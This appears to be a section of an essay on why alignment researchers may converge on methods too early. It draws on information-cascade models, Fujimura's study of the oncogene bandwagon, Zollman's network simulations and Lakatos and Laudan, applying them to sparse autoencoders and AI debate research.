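The 2020 result lowered interest in debates that explore only a small part of a huge argument, but it did not settle whether they could work. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix, but they did not claim that none was possible, and they named finding a restricted class of trustworthy arguments as one way forward. Theoretical work on such debates nearly stopped for several years, while experiments on debate continued.

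The 2025 paper reopened that work. Within sixteen months, other researchers had corrected its theorem, tried to train models with its protocol and proved limits on what the protocol can do. None of this overturned the 2020 conclusion. Barnes and Christiano had said that arguments could be trusted if they were robust enough to survive many flaws, and stability is a precise version of that condition. They also made a more pessimistic claim, that many important decisions have no such argument. No theorem can settle that claim, because it is about the world rather than the rules of debate, and researchers have not yet tried to measure it in experiments.

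## Why researchers may agree too early, and when early agreement is reasonable

Many interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders before anyone had compared them properly with probes. Most theorists did not study one kind of debate for years after 2020, although nobody had shown that it could not work. In both cases, many researchers made the same choice on rather little evidence. Economists have shown that this can happen even among people who reason perfectly well and don't care about fitting in, so fashion is not the only possible explanation.

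### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of people who each decide whether to adopt something. Each person has one piece of private evidence, called a signal, and can see what everyone earlier in the line chose, but not why. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

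Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. Ann tries a new method, gets a good result and adopts it. Bob can infer from her choice that her result was good. If his is good too, he adopts the method. If his is bad, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he rejects the method, and the next person has only their own result to go on.

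When Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol knows of two good results. Even if hers is bad, the evidence is two to one in favour, so she should adopt. She would have adopted either way, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

Each pair of people therefore has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of starting a cascade on the right answer and a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of starting one on the wrong answer. The other 42% of the time they disagree, and the next pair begins again. The chance that the group ends up locked onto the wrong answer is:

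0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

By the time six people have chosen, the chance that a cascade has started is 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%. Once it has started, even a thousand more choices add no information. A majority vote of eleven people judging independently would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) points out that when signals are right two times in three, a cascade is wrong one time in five, even after a hundred people have chosen.

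The exact figure depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. In Welch's (2023) lecture slides, *IC*, they follow their own signal, as above. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin, so Bob's choice is less informative and the group does considerably worse.

| How people decide | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% |
| Everyone copies a first person who is right 71% of the time | 71% |
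| Cascade, with a coin toss when the evidence is balanced | 75.3% |
| Cascade, with own signal when the evidence is balanced | 84.5% |
| Majority vote of eleven independent people | 92.2% |

In the second row, the leader is slightly better informed. Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, so Bob should defer to her even when his own result disagrees. So should everyone else, and the whole group relies on one person's evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

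Everyone in this model acts sensibly. By copying the others, Carol is right 84.5% of the time instead of 70%. But the people after her never get the benefit of her evidence. An overconfident person who follows their own signal helps them by revealing it.

Hedging can make things worse. Suppose people can also choose a halfway option, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its distance from the truth. Committing fully to the more likely answer has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1² = 0.3, while the halfway option always has a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25. Ann therefore picks the halfway option whatever her result was. Bob learns nothing from her choice and does the same, as does everyone after him. Something similar may happen when everyone calls a method "promising", which is safe to say after a good or bad result.

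A cascade is easy to break because it rests on the evidence of only a few people. If somebody publishes one bad result that is as reliable as a single person's signal, the next person who also gets a bad result has equal evidence for and against, and stops copying. When signals are right 75% of the time and people toss a coin if their evidence is balanced, the 1992 paper puts the chance of the right cascade at 81% without public evidence. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

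One of the paper's examples comes from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Nobody grew it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They had adopted the corn for its yield, which was easy to measure, but taste mattered more to them. Because they ate the corn themselves, they discovered the problem within a few harvests.

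Bikhchandani and colleagues thought scientific theories could spread in cascades too, because hardly anyone can check the evidence for most of what they believe. They expected a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. But researchers publish their results, and in a version of the model where everyone can see everyone else's signals, a large group almost always gets the right answer. The model therefore fits research best where evidence stays private. A student who spends three months failing to find a use for sparse autoencoders may well publish nothing, and then others know only that the student chose to work on them.

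In 2023, two groups independently reported that the latents of sparse autoencoders were readable. Two good signals are enough to start a cascade. If the hundreds of people who followed were relying on those results, the fact that so many followed was not further evidence. Those who trained autoencoders and reported their results did add evidence, but mostly about whether latents were readable, which was no longer much in doubt.

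### Bandwagons and standard tools

People also join a popular line of research because it is easy to join and good for their careers. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, defines a scientific bandwagon as many people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. She studied the rise of the oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer.

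The theory spread together with a set of standard tools for manipulating DNA. In the 1970s only a few specialists could do this work. By the mid-1980s a laboratory could buy manuals with step-by-step recipes, order enzymes by post and use machines for tasks that had once taken up a doctoral thesis. Supporters of the theory gave away so many samples of the genes they studied that one group had a technician making and sending them full-time, until a non-profit collection took over.

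The package gave researchers what Fujimura calls doable problems, meaning projects that a laboratory could finish with its own staff and money and that other people would want to read about. One researcher told her that everyone knew the next steps were to identify a protein, then clone and sequence its gene. A student who switched from immunology to oncogenes recalled his professor telling him, "There's the funding, go for it." Most people in the area published between two and fifteen papers a year.

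The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may come from relabelling existing projects, because the category was new in 1983. But the institutes' support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 people were joining this line of research mainly because many others already had.

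There were drawbacks. The director of the National Cancer Institute said that chemotherapy research had been cut by about 30% in six years, though he gave scientific reasons for the cut. A senior scientist complained that new professors needed quick results to win grants, so they avoided the hardest problems and added a little piece to a "well-plowed field". Another of Fujimura's interviewees said that most of the audience at one conference were awed by a talk on oncogenes and couldn't judge the difficulties in the data.

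Yet the idea was a good one. J. Michael Bishop, whose 1983 review article Fujimura treats as a rallying cry for the package, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for discovering that cancer genes in certain viruses come from normal cells (*Retroviruses and Oncogenes II*, his Nobel lecture). Researchers later developed drugs that block the products of oncogenes, such as imatinib for one form of leukaemia. So a researcher can join a bandwagon for career reasons and still work on something true and useful, and evidence of careerism is not evidence that the idea is wrong.

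Sparse autoencoders came in a similar package, with superposition as the theory and tools that included a short training recipe, tutorials and free collections of trained dictionaries. Lowering the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity was a very doable problem because it took months rather than years and produced a graph that clearly showed which method did best. Causal tracing also came with an explanation of where models store facts and an editing method that seemed to confirm it.

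Fujimura leaves open whether such packages matter in other bandwagons, and autoencoder research differs from oncogene research in at least one important way. Oncogene researchers could use their tools to test their theory quite directly, by putting a suspected cancer gene into healthy cells and seeing whether the cells changed. Training an autoencoder does not test whether its latents are the concepts a model uses, and even steering is only weak evidence that they are. A standard package is more dangerous when researchers can use it productively for years without testing the theory behind it.

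### When everyone hears the news at once

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a group can reach the wrong conclusion because its members see one another's evidence too soon, whereas cascades go wrong because people see too little of it.

In his example, four medical researchers are deciding between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. They think it 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% likely that the new treatment is better. It really is better, but only the last two believe this, so only they try it. Each gets slightly discouraging results, which are 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse.

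When the four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls from 66% to 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, and since they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the optimist had not heard about the other bad result, her confidence would have fallen only to 56%. She would have kept using the new treatment and might have found out that it worked.

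Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers. When each researcher heard only from two neighbours in a ring, the group settled on the better treatment more often than when everyone heard from everyone. But it took longer, because results favouring the better treatment also spread slowly around the ring.

Several philosophers took this as a reason to think that scientists might do better with less communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) checked how far the result depends on Zollman's numbers. In his simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

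The advantage also shrank as groups grew or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment in 100% of runs, compared with 99.12% for the fully connected group. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and her colleagues never found a case in this model where the connected group was more accurate, so the effect may persist at a level too small to detect.

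They conclude that the structure of communication matters only when the question is hard, meaning that the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Alignment research is often like this. But they point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. A group can get the same protection against agreeing too early if some members keep testing an unpopular option, or if everyone demands more data before giving up on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many things known to improve a group's solutions work by keeping different ideas under consideration for longer.

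In Zollman's model, the only permanent mistake researchers make is giving up on something good. People using a new treatment that is worse eventually notice, but if everyone abandons a better one, nobody produces the result that would bring them back. The model is therefore a better argument against abandoning sparse autoencoders in 2025, or debates about huge arguments in 2020, than against adopting a method too eagerly. In both cases some people kept working on the method, and that led to the later results.

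The reassuring part of the model, that people notice a bad method by using it, depends on their getting the relevant feedback. A doctor sees whether patients recover, but researchers who score autoencoders by reconstruction error get no comparable feedback on whether their method works.

### How often other fields change their minds

If other fields often overturn accepted results, a few reversals in alignment research are not very surprising. Medicine has some of the best figures on this. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 studies that each had more than 1,000 citations and reported that a treatment worked. Larger or better-controlled later studies contradicted seven of them (16%), found weaker effects for another seven, and confirmed 20. The remaining 11 were largely unchallenged.

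Findings based on stronger original evidence held up much better. Five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random were later contradicted or weakened, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than an older or less intensive alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

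Machine learning has had similar trouble with weak baselines. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

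Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom reported in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018) that a standard older type of language model, properly tuned, outperformed several newer designs. The earlier comparisons probably measured the effort put into tuning each model as well as the quality of its design.

We can't infer from these figures how often alignment researchers are wrong. Ioannidis chose famous studies, and Prasad's group could count only practices that somebody had doubted enough to test, in studies that a leading journal chose to publish. A random sample of medical practices might have a much lower reversal rate. The machine-learning studies also began with a suspicion that progress was less than it seemed.

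Alignment research has an even worse selection problem. People discuss cases like sparse autoencoders and causal tracing because somebody reopened the question. To estimate how often accepted claims or methods are reversed, one would have to list all those the field had accepted by some date, without knowing what happened next, and then follow them all up. One would also have to decide what counts as a reversal, which is harder than judging whether a drug outperforms a placebo. DeepMind's team, for example, changed its priorities without concluding that sparse autoencoders were useless.

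A reversal also doesn't show that people agreed too early. A doctor who follows the result of a good randomised trial is acting reasonably, even if a larger trial later gives a different result. The comparison with medicine and machine learning is more useful for deciding which results to distrust. Weak controls and untuned baselines were warning signs in both fields, and the early gains from sparse autoencoder probes disappeared for much the same reason.

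### Working on an idea without believing it

Larry Laudan argues in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that accepting a theory and pursuing it are separate decisions. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it only means working on it, which can be worthwhile even when a rival has far more evidence behind it. Most criticism of early agreement overlooks this distinction and assumes that people who work on something together also believe in it.

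Laudan argues that researchers should accept a theory based on how many important problems it has solved, and pursue it based on how fast it is solving them. One of his examples is John Dalton's atomic theory, which attracted chemists in the early nineteenth century more for its promise than for what it had achieved. By this standard, it was reasonable to pursue sparse autoencoders in 2023, because they had quickly produced readable units where earlier work had mostly failed, and they took few resources to try. It would not yet have been reasonable to accept that the latents were the model's real concepts.

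The distinction doesn't justify every early agreement. Laudan's rule depends on how progress is measured. Somebody applying it to sparse autoencoders in 2024 could have found rapid progress if they looked at reconstruction error, or hardly any if they looked at practical tasks. And since time is limited, pursuing one idea means neglecting others, so the choice still needs a defence when nearly everyone makes it.

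Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives a reason to be patient with new ideas. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a set of central ideas and a surrounding layer of assumptions that they can revise when a prediction fails. A young programme will face many apparent refutations and may need decades to prove its worth, so few good programmes would survive if people dropped every one at its first failures.

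He uses the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, which seemed to clearly refute the proposal. A century later, chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's supporters had been right to suspect that the samples were not as pure as they seemed, though for most of that time they had no good way to show it.

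The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, no amount of failure makes it irrational to continue a programme, because it might always recover later. Lakatos more or less conceded this. He allowed people to stay with a failing programme if they were honest about its record, but he thought journals and funders could reasonably turn them down. This is a useful rule about honesty, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to stop. Prout's case also took a century, and researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long.

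A more useful argument for early agreement is that when many researchers work on the same idea, they find out sooner whether it fails. Suppose an old method is known to succeed 50% of the time, and a new one succeeds 52% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 4,900 trials of the new method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If ten teams can each run 490 trials a year, together they can test one new method in a year. If each team tests a different method, they wait ten years for any answer, but then get ten at once.

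In this example, concentrating brings the first answer sooner but doesn't reduce the total work. An earlier answer is valuable if it affects what people should try next. In real research, concentrating can also reduce the total work, because teams that study the same thing can share tools, as many did with Google DeepMind's dictionaries. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, and DeepMind's team changed course in March 2025. Seventeen months is quick by the standards of medicine, and the change would probably have taken much longer if only two or three people had been interested.

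The argument works only if some teams run tests that could show failure. Ten teams that all improve the same score are not ten times as likely to discover that the score is misleading. DeepMind's own team later regretted learning so little this way in early 2024. Concentrated effort would be reasonable if many people worked on one method and a few of them tried hard to beat it with something simple.

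### Telling a fashion from a reasonable bet

A fashion and a reasonable bet can look the same while they are growing, since in both cases many people start doing the same thing. What those people wrote at the time can help somewhat in telling the two apart. People who are making a bet should be able to say roughly how likely it is to succeed and what would make them stop, and they need to have said so before the results came in. Recollections are much less reliable, because people tend to remember having had doubts.

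Anthropic's public summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* was worded more confidently than the paper, and a student choosing a first project may have read only the summary. A cautious paper therefore shows that its writers pursued an idea they were unsure of, but it is weak evidence about how sure the people who followed them were. Measuring that would require something like an anonymous survey of researchers before a leading laboratory announced its view. Like having junior judges vote first, this would keep the more influential opinion from affecting the others.

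Baseline comparisons are probably the most informative evidence, because they are quick to run and can be dated. A linear probe takes minutes to train. If a community spends a year developing a method before comparing it with a probe on a practical task, it was either not very interested in the answer or had a reason to think the comparison didn't matter yet. The second is possible, since someone who wants to discover unknown concepts may fairly say that a probe for known ones is the wrong competitor. But they should then name the right competitor, and in 2023 few people did.

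Fujimura could trace the oncogene bandwagon through government grants. For alignment research, the equivalent would be a yearly count of grants, job advertisements and student projects for each method. When the counts changed would matter more than the totals. Funding and jobs should rise and fall with results if people were making a reasonable bet, but if they were following a leader, the numbers should stay steady through bad results and fall when the leader leaves.

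This test is hard to apply to sparse autoencoders because the large study of probing came out only a month before DeepMind's statement. Anyone who left the area that spring could have been reacting to either. Counts of this kind would also have to allow for relabelling, as with the oncogene grants, because researchers can rename a project much faster than they can change the work itself.

How a group treats dissent is harder to count, but it can reveal a good deal. A group making a bet benefits from critics, who may find the flaw early. It should answer their arguments, publish their negative results and keep hiring them. Nanda, for example, debated the sceptics in 2023 and later helped publish results that went against his own team's work. But good behaviour by a few prominent people does not prove that a junior researcher could have done the same without being penalised.

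The same tests apply to people who abandon a method. When Garriga-Alonso's colleagues told him that sparse autoencoders didn't work and hinted that he should do something else, he could fairly have asked which result had persuaded them. A colleague who could name the experiment, its baseline and the tasks it covered had changed their mind because of evidence, but one who could name only the laboratory was in the same position as Carol.
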